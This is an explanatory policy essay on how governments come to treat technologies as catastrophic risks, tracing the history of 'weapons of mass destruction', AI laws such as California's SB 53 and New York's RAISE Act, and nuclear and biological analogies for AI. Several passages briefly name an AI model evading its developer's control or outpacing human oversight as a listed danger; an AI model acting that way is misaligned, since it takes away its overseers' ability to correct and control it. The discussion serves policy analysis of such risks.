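# How governments come to treat a technology as a catastrophic risk, and the part played by nuclear and biological analogies

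## What it means to treat a technology as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a danger of mass death or damage on a national or global scale. Many technologies that kill people don't count as catastrophic risks. Governments regulate cars, pesticides and mining explosives through ordinary ministries and courts, and accept a certain number of deaths from their use. For a few technologies, they have created laws, agencies and treaties that apply only to those technologies. The dangers that governments treat this way, as able to cause mass death and needing their own rules, form a catastrophic class.

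Nuclear and biological weapons are the models for technologies treated as catastrophic risks. A nuclear weapon gets its explosive energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei, or from both splitting heavy nuclei and fusing light ones. A single bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima in August 1945. A biological weapon spreads germs, or toxins made by living things, to sicken or kill people, animals or crops. Governments face different problems in controlling the two. Making the uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes large industrial plants, which outsiders have some chance of spotting. Germs multiply by themselves, and the tanks that grow them for a weapon can also grow them for a vaccine.

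Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are officially called "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD), a category that a United Nations commission defined in 1948. Current laws and the safety policies of AI companies more often use the abbreviation CBRN.

Artificial intelligence, particularly frontier AI, is the newest candidate for treatment as a catastrophic risk. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that atomic bomb scientists founded in 1945, uses "frontier AI" in *Converging Risks* (2026) to mean the most capable AI systems available at a given time. In practice, these are general-purpose systems that can write software, work through technical papers and plan tasks with many steps. The systems that meet this definition change as the technology advances, which makes it hard for legislators to specify whom a law covers. California's legislature therefore set a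 numerical threshold in Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The bill defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires a state department to review that definition every year from 2027.

Laws differ widely on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. In December 2022, the United States Congress defined global catastrophic risk in federal law as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It used a separate term, existential risk, for human extinction. California's threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. The crash of one full airliner would meet that casualty threshold. An official who calls a technology "catastrophic"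 under the Californian definition may therefore mean something far less severe than most listeners will assume.

### Four steps

Officials can acknowledge that a technology is dangerous, place the danger in a special class, meet with other governments about it, and accept binding limits. These are separate acts, and a government can stop after any of them. A minister's announcement that a technology could kill millions, for example, does not imply that the government sees it as it sees nuclear weapons, that talks with other governments have begun, or that restrictions will follow.

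Acknowledging the risk is the easiest step for a government to take. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was bringing the world to a dangerous tipping point. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could grow faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Burnham also attached some plans to the warning. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a new cabinet committee and a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree with the other G20 countries during its presidency of the group in 2027. At the start of December 2026 the compact was still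 a proposal.

A risk can stay at acknowledgement for a long time. In the 2022 statute Congress named pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and threats from "emerging technologies", and ordered officials to assess such risks and to report on them every ten years. Supervolcanoes have stopped about there: they are on the list, and governments have written no separate body of rules for them. (Nobody builds a volcano, so there is less to write rules about. But the general phrase about emerging technologies restricted nobody either.)

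When officials classify a technology as a catastrophic risk, they give the danger its own rules. Senate Bill 53, for example, imposes duties that refer to catastrophic risk by name. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks and then follow it. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The bill does not forbid companies to train any model, however capable. Whether the public will accept exceptional rules is a separate question, which political scientists study under the name securitisation. Classification also need not lead governments to meet. American investigators called the pressure-cooker bomb at the 2013 Boston Marathon a weapon of mass destruction in their criminal complaint, but no international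 conference on such bombs followed.

Convening means that governments meet formally to discuss a risk, whether or not they then accept limits. They first met formally on the safety of advanced AI at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes statements from both governments. The statements use nearly the same wording, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

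Two months later President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen and afterwards announced "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the two leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* shows that neither government put that understanding into a written statement after the talks. AI had therefore reached the convening stage between the two countries but, at least for the moment, had gone no further.

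A binding limit is a legal obligation that restricts what a government, or the people under its authority, may make, hold or do. States usually set such limits on one another through arms-control treaties, which restrict or ban certain weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the world's states have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, while five that had already tested them kept theirs. Verification is how the parties to a treaty check that the others comply. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear plants and account for the material in them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is also binding and bans a whole kind of weapon, but it has no inspectors to check compliance.

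On 29 September 2026, the president and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, a hostile commentary, objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. On those facts, the accord is a promise that counts as acknowledgement rather than a binding limit, even with the president's signature.

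The four steps do not always come in the same order. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, two decades before the UN grouped such weapons with atomic ones. Not every danger goes through all four steps, and a country that has taken one does not necessarily take the next.

### Likeness and contribution

People may argue that a new technology is like nuclear and biological weapons, or that it could help someone make them. These two arguments need different evidence.

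The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is roughly that both are enormously powerful technologies that states race to acquire, so the solution states found for nuclear weapons should also work for AI. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) argues that since many nations have nuclear weapons and none has used one in war since 1945, the world has built guardrails around a dangerous technology and can do so again. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts who may have the bomb but does not forbid the five recognised powers to use it, and governments with nuclear weapons have had other reasons to hold back, above all fear of retaliation. The record since 1945 shows that a terrible weapon can go unused, but not how much of that is due to agreements.

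*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways. Nuclear weapons began inside government and stayed with a small number of actors. AI is a general-purpose technology, built largely by private companies, and it spreads quickly among firms, states and everyone else. Controls that worked by monitoring a few governments and a few kinds of facility may be much less effective for AI.

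The same briefing nonetheless lists the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons among the dangers that AI makes worse. A technology can contribute to a weapon without resembling one, as a chemistry textbook might help someone make a nerve agent. One of the routes to catastrophe in Senate Bill 53 is a frontier model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The legislature excluded information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than such a model, so what matters is how much the model adds to what a library and a search engine provide.

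Researchers can in principle measure that difference by giving one group of people the model and another group only ordinary sources, then comparing how far each gets. Without such a trial, the evidence is harder to interpret than it seems. *Converging Risks* warns that a model may do well in a virology test and still be of little practical use to someone attempting a biological attack. A California Senate press release quotes the state's expert working group on frontier AI, which found that evidence of CBRN risks from novices using AI had grown since its March 2025 draft. The group pointed to AI companies' own reports of jumps in capability. Those companies know their models best, but they also have commercial reasons to present them as powerful, so outside tests would make the finding firmer.

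The two arguments also lead to different policies. If AI is like a nuclear weapon, governments need to control who may build it and how capable it may become, and other countries need a way to verify those limits. If the worry is that AI could help someone make a weapon, governments can leave the class of catastrophic technologies as it is and concentrate on particular AI capabilities and on the later steps a weapon-maker would need, such as ordering genetic material.

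The fear that AI will contribute to other dangers also requires fewer assumptions about how AI will develop. The Federation of American Scientists sorts opinion on AI into three camps: those who see a mirage, those who see a powerful but "normal" technology that will spread over decades, and those who expect autonomous systems that may escape human control. Someone in the "normal" camp can reject most talk of AI as the new atomic bomb and still worry that it will help less skilled people do dangerous biology. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype has reason to doubt both the bomb comparison and the worry about biology.

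Official texts often group dangers that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons with dangers that don't. Senate Bill 53 puts three dangers in one definition, with the same threshold of harm: a model that helps with a CBRN weapon, a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The legislature treated these dangers as alike for legal purposes without claiming that an escaped AI system resembles a nuclear bomb, and the legal treatment may matter more than such a claim would.

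### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments that try to control a technology face a problem of timing known as the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can still change its course but does not know what to change, because the harms are unclear. Once the harms are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology and made it hard to change.

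Frontier AI fits the description closely. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask anyone with a proposal whether they expect the evidence that would change their minds to arrive before the chance to act has gone. For AI the answer may well be no, since testing is slow and a model's successor may be in use by the time evaluators have strong evidence about the original. The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham, which combines a grave warning with the words "highly uncertain", is an example of advice given on the early side of the dilemma.

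A government that acts early on a guess may restrict the wrong technology, or restrict the right one ineffectively. The dilemma is therefore not an argument for acting early, though it is sometimes quoted as one. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct when they turn out badly. California's yearly review of what counts as a frontier model is consistent with that advice. Classing a technology as a catastrophic risk fits the advice less well, because treaties and agencies, like technologies, become hard to change once they are established.

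### Landmarks, 1939 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium could make a new and extremely powerful bomb |
| August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| January 1946 | The UN General Assembly, in its first resolution, creates an Atomic Energy Commission |
| August 1948 | A UN commission defines weapons of mass destruction |
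| October 1962 | The United States and the Soviet Union come close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba |
| July 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
| April 1972 | The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature |
| November 1983 | American television broadcasts *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war |
| November 2023 | Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park |
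| September 2025 | California enacts Senate Bill 53, with a legal definition of catastrophic risk from AI |
| September 2026 | The United States and China agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump announces "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi; Burnham calls for a G20 compact |

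## How "weapons of mass destruction" became an official category

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is older than the atomic bomb. *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (Carus, 2012), a survey for the US National Defense University, traces the phrase to 1937, when the Archbishop of Canterbury, Cosmo Lang, spoke with horror of the weapons another great war would bring. Lang probably had in mind the bombing of cities in Spain and China that year. If so, the phrase first referred to ordinary high explosives, which the United Nations later left out of the category.

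The category entered diplomacy on 15 November 1945, when President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and William Mackenzie King, issued a joint declaration on atomic energy. They called the atomic bomb a "means of destruction hitherto unknown" and accepted that no country could keep a monopoly on it (Carnegie Endowment, *Nonproliferation Turns 60*, 2005). They also wanted a UN commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction" (Truman Library, 1945).

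Those last words went beyond atomic energy, the subject of the declaration. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Martin, 2012) reports that Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, claimed to have written them and to have meant them to cover biological weapons. The General Assembly repeated the wording in its first resolution, 1(I) of 24 January 1946, which created the UN Atomic Energy Commission. In a resolution that December, it widened the clause to weapons adaptable to mass destruction "now or in the future". Neither resolution listed the other weapons.

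### A line between two commissions

The UN eventually had to define "weapons of mass destruction" because it had divided work on disarmament between two bodies. In February 1947 the Security Council set up the second, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, to work on reducing ordinary forces, and barred it from any matter that belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission. Its members couldn't tell what they could discuss until they had settled which weapons lay outside their mandate, which Martin gives as the reason they took up the question.

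Soviet diplomats kept trying to bring atomic and conventional weapons into one negotiation. American officials wanted a firm line between the two and meant to refuse. *General Disarmament Including Atomic Weapons*, a State Department position paper of 1947, lists six reasons for refusing. Some concerned atomic energy itself, which was new, complicated and understood by few people. Another was that governments hoped to eliminate atomic weapons but only to regulate and reduce conventional ones. The officials also suspected that Moscow wanted to embarrass them and to obtain controls that would be "meaningless and a fraud". Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time, so it seems fair to read the six reasons as a bargaining position as well as an analysis.

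All six concern only atomic energy. Biological and chemical weapons were in the same class as atomic weapons because of a phrase in the 1945 declaration.

According to TIME's *Armaments*, Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed that the commission define the class purely by the amount of damage. His draft covered any invention that could kill and destroy "on the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake". It named no weapons, so a large enough fleet of bombers carrying incendiaries might have qualified, while a shell of mustard gas would not have. The scale was also very imprecise, since a flood may drown six people or a million.

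The commission did not adopt it. The resolution it passed on 12 August 1948, which the UN's *Commission for Conventional Armaments* (1948) records, was mostly a list: "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons". The resolution also included any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other weapons listed.

The commission's list is odd if it was meant to cover the deadliest weapons of the day. It included radioactive material weapons, which scatter radioactive substances without a nuclear explosion, although nobody had one. A later UN account of the 1960s still describes them as "not known to exist as yet". The commission left out incendiary bombs, which had killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945.

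Delegates knew that the category grouped unlike weapons. In a UN record of a debate in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, one of them grants that atomic and biological weapons raised "very different questions". The definition was also not binding. It was a commission's resolution about its own agenda, and in *Resolution 77 (1949)* the UN Security Council simply directed the Secretary-General to pass on the commission's report. Yet the phrase went into treaties. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments agreed not to put nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit. They did not define the term, and lawyers who want to know what it covers usually go back to the 1948 definition.

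### The clause on future weapons

The last part of the 1948 text left the category open to future weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1977) treats this as evidence that governments had long expected military research to produce new devices as destructive as nuclear weapons. In 1975 the Soviet Union acted on that expectation by asking the General Assembly to consider a ban on developing new types of weapons of mass destruction, and the Assembly put the item on its agenda.

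Soviet diplomats wanted one general treaty that would ban the whole category in advance. The possible weapons they named included particle beams, infrasound and electromagnetic radiation. Western governments answered that nobody could verify a ban on weapons that nobody could describe, and that governments should instead negotiate on particular weapons as they emerged. This objection had some merit, because a treaty against an undefined category forbids either very little or, if inspectors take it seriously, a good deal of ordinary physics research. But waiting runs into the Collingridge dilemma again, because by the time a weapon is definite enough to describe, some army may already depend on it.

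The effort produced only one draft treaty, a joint proposal by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1979 to ban radiological weapons, which had been on the list since 1948. The negotiations in Geneva never finished it. The Assembly reaffirmed the 1948 definition in 1977 and has kept returning to the item on new weapons, but governments have still not agreed to add any weapon under the definition's clause on new weapons. The commission foresaw new types, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979) notes, but it gave no court, agency or committee the authority to rule that a weapon's effects were comparable.

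### More than forty definitions

Governments, especially the American government, later wrote their own definitions. Carus found more than 40 official or semi-official ones and concluded that most are variations on five. Some simply list nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, sometimes adding radiological weapons or high explosives. Others require that a weapon be able to cause mass casualties or great destruction. The Pentagon has used several definitions that contradict one another, and some that differ from the White House's.

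These differences affect who is responsible for what. A lorry full of fertiliser explosive is a weapon of mass destruction under a list that includes high explosives, but not under one that stops at CBRN. A vial with only enough ricin, a plant poison, to kill one person counts under a list of weapon types but not under a definition that requires mass casualties. Two officials can therefore agree that "preventing WMD terrorism" is their first priority while having different attacks in mind.

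Some specialists would rather drop the phrase. A former Pentagon arms-control official, who wrote the word history *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon*, recalls that the staff tried to discourage the term in the early 1990s because nuclear weapons were "orders of magnitude more destructive" than even chemical or biological ones. Cirincione (2005), in *The End of "WMD"*, explained that his reference book on proliferation would no longer use the term because it confused officials and the public and helped to justify policies that more exact language would not support. Panofsky, in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, pointed out that a worldwide norm forbids states even to possess chemical and biological weapons, yet five states may lawfully possess nuclear weapons, even though these are by far the most destructive weapons in existence.

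Casualty figures support the objection for chemical weapons. The sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing thirteen people. The bomb at Hiroshima had killed about 140,000 by the end of 1945. The objection is weaker for biological weapons. In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax, spread over Washington on a calm night, could kill between one and three million people, more than it estimated for a one-megaton hydrogen bomb. That figure comes from a model that assumes favourable weather and a competent attacker. The anthrax letters of 2001, the best-known real attack with the same germ, killed five. But defence planners worry about the harm a weapon could do, and by that measure some biological weapons do belong beside nuclear ones.

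Enemark (2011), in *Farewell to WMD*, also argues for abandoning the term but admits that it is well entrenched. The Pentagon's 2010 review of nuclear policy used the abbreviation ten times. Michelle Bentley takes a different view in *Weapons of Mass Destruction and US Foreign Policy*, a history of the concept since about 1945. She accepts that the weapons differ vastly but thinks that critics who look for the correct definition misunderstand how political language works, because politicians have made and remade the phrase's meaning as they used it. Her argument seems right as history, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide which agency is responsible for a lorry bomb.

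### Lethality and stigma

Reputation might explain the list if destructive power doesn't. Two political scientists have written histories of the revulsion at particular weapons, which bear on this question in different ways.

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price argues that nothing inherent in gas explains why people regard it with special horror. He accepts that gas is harmful, but argues that people could have singled out something else for condemnation. At The Hague in 1899, governments banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, before any army had a useful one. Armies then used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, where it killed roughly 90,000 soldiers, about 1% of the military dead. Artillery killed far more but acquired no taboo. After the war, according to Price, American chemical manufacturers played up the terrible potential of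 gas to win tariffs and government support, which helped convince the public that it was a weapon like no other.

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald traces American decisions about using nuclear weapons from 1945 to the Gulf War of 1991. She finds no taboo at the start. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, still hoped to persuade the world that atomic weapons were like any others. By the Vietnam War, senior officials treated nuclear use as close to unthinkable, even though North Vietnam had no bomb to retaliate with. It did have a nuclear-armed ally in Moscow, so fear may explain more of that case than Tannenwald allows. The weapons became more powerful over those decades, so she looks to norms and public opinion to explain the change.

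The two histories suggest that different weapons joined the class for different reasons. Nuclear weapons were in it by 1948, before the taboo that Tannenwald describes had formed, because one aircraft with one bomb could destroy a city. Gas was included mainly because governments already despised it and had outlawed it. Biological weapons were included partly for each reason, since the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned their use and scientists expected them to be very deadly. High lethality alone wasn't enough, since incendiary bombs were left out. Perhaps this was because burning Tokyo took hundreds of aircraft, and perhaps because the victors had used incendiary bombs themselves and intended to keep them.

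Calling a weapon a "weapon of mass destruction" adds to its stigma, because people then assume that it is about as bad as the others in the category. Anyone who wants to raise an alarm about a weapon therefore has a reason to use the label.

### Stretching the label

American criminal law contains one of the broadest definitions. In 1994 Congress made it a federal crime to use a weapon of mass destruction, and defined the term to include weapons that spread poison, germs or dangerous radiation. The definition also included any "destructive device", a term from firearms law that covers bombs, grenades, mines and rockets with more than four ounces of propellant.

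Under this definition, investigators could apply the term to the pressure-cooker bombs at the Boston Marathon, which killed three people. IPS's *U.S. Accused of Politicising Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2013) reports the complaint that Washington was stretching the phrase for political ends, after using it about Iraq to mean nuclear, biological and chemical arms. The complaint is fair about the inconsistency, since the definition also covers the hand grenades carried by the soldiers who searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction and found none. It is less fair about the motive, because prosecutors were applying a statute that was nineteen years old.

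Iraq is the more serious case. Oren and Solomon's *Duelfer 5 Years Later ... WMD as a scare tactic* notes that the Bush administration justified the 2003 invasion mainly by citing the danger of weapons of mass destruction. Charles Duelfer, whose team of 1,200 searched the country afterwards, reported to Congress that Iraq had none when the invasion began. Oren and Solomon argue that constant repetition of the phrase created the Iraqi threat as much as it described one.

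That claim probably overstates the phrase's effect. American intelligence agencies concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and they would have been wrong whatever words they used. But they did not think Iraq had a nuclear weapon. They judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme and might have a bomb within the decade, and the State Department's analysts disagreed even with that. A speaker who said "weapons of mass destruction" could draw on the agencies' confidence about chemical and biological weapons while the audience imagined a nuclear explosion. Officials would have had a harder case to make if they had been required to name each weapon separately, so Cirincione's complaint about policies that more precise language would not support fits this case well.

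On 15 December 2025 President Trump applied the label to illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and the main chemicals traffickers use to make it, in an executive order entitled "Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction". The order describes the drug as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and gives two milligrams as a lethal dose. Trump told the attorney general to pursue traffickers, the State and Treasury departments to go after their assets, and the Pentagon to add fentanyl to its plans for domestic chemical incidents.

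The case for the executive order designating fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction rests on the death toll. Synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, were involved in about 48,000 American overdose deaths in 2024, far more than any recognised weapon of mass destruction has caused inside the United States. Fentanyl-type drugs have also been used as a weapon. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of them into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The case against the order is that traffickers sell fentanyl to make money and don't want to kill their customers. Under the criminal statute, a chemical weapon must be designed or intended to kill or injure through its poison, and an executive order can't amend a statute. But the designation could immediately bring in agencies and powers meant for a different kind of danger, including the military.

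Congress, a president and a prosecutor each had authority to apply the term within American law without anyone else's agreement, so none of these uses depended on the UN's clause about comparable effects.

### Thresholds in AI law

The old category doesn't suit advocates of rules for advanced AI well. A writer for War on the Rocks, a national-security site, argues that neither "weapons of mass destruction" nor the CBRN list seems able to accommodate the risks of emerging technologies. An AI model is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and the harm it might do depends on who uses it and for what. Legislators in California and New York have instead defined the class by the size of the harm, which is close to Lindsay's method. They used figures where he had referred to plagues and earthquakes, and, unlike him, they added a list.

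California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires that the harm pass one of two thresholds and come about through one of three listed dangers.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a higher threshold. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, it defined a "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least a billion dollars of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments, which brought the definition into line with California's and halved the casualty threshold. Lawmakers wanted the two states' rules to match, which is a good reason for the change but has little to do with how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

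The European Commission took a different approach in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four "systemic risks" that providers of the most capable models must always assess, but sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of monetary damage. Each provider sets its own levels of acceptable risk, mainly in terms of what the model can do. A separate rule on serious incidents covers harm that has already occurred, and it applies even to a single death.

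| | Senate Bill 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, when the underlying duties of the AI Act began |
| Casualties | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | No minimum; one death makes a serious incident |
| Damage | More than $1 billion in property, from one incident | More than $1 billion in property, from one incident | No figure; "serious harm" to property |
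| Listed dangers | CBRN assistance; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | The same three | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days after a death, for the first report |

Suppose an attacker makes a nerve agent with expert-level help from a frontier model and releases it in a railway station. Sixty people die, and the damage comes to $400 million.

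The 60 deaths exceed the Californian law's threshold of 50, which is enough even though the damage falls well short of the alternative threshold of a billion dollars. Help with a chemical weapon is on the law's list, and all the deaths come from one incident. The event therefore counts as a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the developer must report it. The developer's obvious defence would be the law's exclusion for public information, which may apply if the attacker could have found much the same instructions in a library. Lawyers would argue over how much the model had added.

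New York's RAISE Act would not cover an attack in December 2026, because it takes effect in January 2027. The same attack after that date would meet the Act's definition, and the developer would have three days to report it instead of fifteen. Under the June 2025 version, 60 deaths would not have met the definition unless another 40 people had been seriously injured.

A company that has signed the European code must report even a single death once it has reason to think its model was involved. It should also have assessed the model's risks before release, including the risk of chemical weapons.

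Suppose the same 60 deaths and 400 million dollars resulted from a medical error. A hospital group runs its prescriptions through software built on a frontier model, and the patients die because the model miscalculates a dose. Nobody made a weapon, the model did nothing that would be murder or assault if a person did it, and it did not escape anyone's control. The American definitions don't cover this case, however many patients die, but the European duty to report still applies because it depends on the deaths and the model's part in them.

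The two cases would be classified differently again under the older texts. The nerve agent is a weapon of mass destruction under the 1948 definition and American criminal law, and would be even if it had killed nobody. Under Lindsay's draft, 60 deaths would probably have been too few for a weapon to qualify.

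## How officials reason from nuclear and biological analogies

Officials who face an unfamiliar danger rarely have much direct evidence about it, so they compare it with one they know. They see that the two are alike in some obvious ways and infer a further similarity that nobody has confirmed. One example is the argument that the methods that contained the atomic bomb should also contain AI. People who argue this way may be wrong about the methods even if they are right about the danger.

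Yuen Foong Khong, a political scientist, gave a detailed account of this kind of reasoning in *Analogies at War* (1992). Sceptics held that leaders decide on other grounds and pick a historical comparison afterwards to sell the decision. Khong replied that leaders also think with comparisons, and he identified six tasks for which they use them:

1. defining the situation they face
2. judging what is at stake
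3. finding a prescription, meaning a course of action
4. predicting each option's chances of success
5. judging whether each option is morally right
6. spotting the dangers of each option

Khong tested this account on the American decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large ground forces to South Vietnam. He read declassified records and interviewed former officials. In private, where they had less need to persuade the public, officials often compared Vietnam with Korea, where American-led forces had driven back the communist invasion of South Korea that began in June 1950.

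American officials used the Korean War for all six tasks. With Korea in mind, they saw the Vietnam War, which was partly a civil war, as an attack by one state on another. They thought that communists elsewhere would be emboldened if the United States gave way. They concluded that the United States should send troops, that defending a victim of aggression was right, and that the troops would probably succeed, since South Korea had survived. They also remembered that China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border.

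Khong's best evidence is the memory of China's intervention in the Korean War. On 27 July 1965 President Johnson put five options to his National Security Council: bomb the North on a massive scale, withdraw, hold on with the forces already there, call up the reserves and declare an emergency, or quietly send the troops that commanders wanted. He chose the last. A general wish to contain communism would explain why he fought, but it is equally consistent with the harsher options, whereas fear of bringing in China explains why he rejected them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because calling up the reserves would also have endangered the domestic programme Johnson was trying to get through Congress.

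George Ball, the under secretary of state, had attacked the comparison with Korea in a long memorandum of October 1964. He pointed out that in Korea the United States had a UN mandate, troops from many allies, a stable government to defend, a population that years of war had not worn out, and an open invasion to repel. It had none of these advantages in Vietnam. Ball preferred a comparison with the French, who had lost a war there in 1954. He changed few minds. Khong's explanation, drawn from cognitive psychology, is that people tend to choose a comparison because it is superficially similar and vivid in memory, and then notice the facts that fit it and discount the rest.

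### Listing likenesses and differences

Ball had done roughly what two Harvard historians, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, later recommended to all officials. A War on the Rocks essay describes their *Thinking in Time* (1986) as an attempt to improve on the haphazard use of history that had contributed to earlier policy failures. Neustadt and May advised officials to sort the facts of a case into known, unclear and presumed. Officials should then list how each historical comparison that came to mind resembled the present case and how it differed, before anyone discussed what to do.

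In early 1976 a swine influenza virus killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Officials knew that it had passed from person to person, and blood tests suggested that about two hundred recruits had caught it. They did not know whether it would spread beyond the base or how deadly it would be. Many presumed that it would return in the autumn, and they thought of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed at least half a million Americans.

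The 1976 outbreak resembled the 1918 pandemic in a few alarming ways. Old people's blood suggested that the two viruses were closely related, most people under fifty had no immunity, and the new virus had killed a healthy young man. But there were more differences than similarities. The 1918 virus had killed on a huge scale, while the new one had killed one person, and investigators couldn't find it spreading anywhere else. Doctors in 1976 also had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the victims of 1918, and they knew how to make a vaccine.

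David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, told the White House budget director to expect the 1918 flu virus to return and kill a million Americans. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. No epidemic followed, and officials suspended the programme in December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated and some had developed a rare form of paralysis.

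Officials with both lists in front of them might have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for a second outbreak. That choice looks better in hindsight because the virus didn't spread. Vaccinating a country takes months, and if the virus had spread, it would have killed many people in the meantime. Neustadt and May's method requires officials to state their assumptions, but they must still decide how much risk to accept.

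### AI as a bomb and as a germ

An official who compares AI to a nuclear weapon will reach different conclusions on Khong's six tasks than one who compares it to a biological weapon.

| Task | AI as a nuclear weapon | AI as a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | Rival states are racing for a decisive weapon | Many laboratories do useful research that could also kill on a huge scale |
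| Judge the stakes | National survival and the balance of power | Public safety everywhere, whoever causes the release |
| Find a prescription | Control scarce materials, send inspectors, deter rivals | Ban weapons but allow research, set laboratory safety levels, build norms among scientists |
| Predict success | Fair, while few factories can make the most advanced chips | Good against accidents in careful laboratories, poor against a state that cheats in secret |
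| Judge morality | A few countries keep what the rest must give up | One rule binds every country, though it may slow useful research |
| Spot the dangers | A rival strikes before it falls behind; inspectors learn secrets | A leak, or a thief with a small sample; trust in rules that nobody checks |

The prescriptions differ because uranium and plutonium are much easier to control than germs. For AI, the nearest equivalent of those metals is the advanced computer chip. Companies train frontier models on many thousands of these chips, which come from very few factories, and inspectors could count them. The states that already had the chips would then deter one another, since each could threaten to retaliate if another attacked it or tried to dominate.

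Since governments can't keep germs scarce, they regulate what people do with them. The Biological Weapons Convention bans work on germs for hostile purposes but permits it for peaceful ones. In laboratories, the precautions depend on how dangerous the germ is. The United States uses four biosafety levels, from an ordinary bench for harmless microbes to sealed rooms and air-supplied suits for Ebola. Scientists have also limited their own work. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments, and at Asilomar, California, the following year they agreed to match containment to the estimated risk.

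Suppose a minister learns that a company is about to train a model far more capable than any before it. An adviser who compares the model to a nuclear weapon will ask how many chips the company has, which rival states have as many, and what those rivals will do when they find out. She may recommend a limit on chips and talks with the main rival. An adviser who compares the model to a pathogen will ask how well the company has sealed its test environment, what the model could do if it got out, and which outsiders have reviewed the experiment. He may recommend strict containment and independent review, and will care less about which country the company is in.

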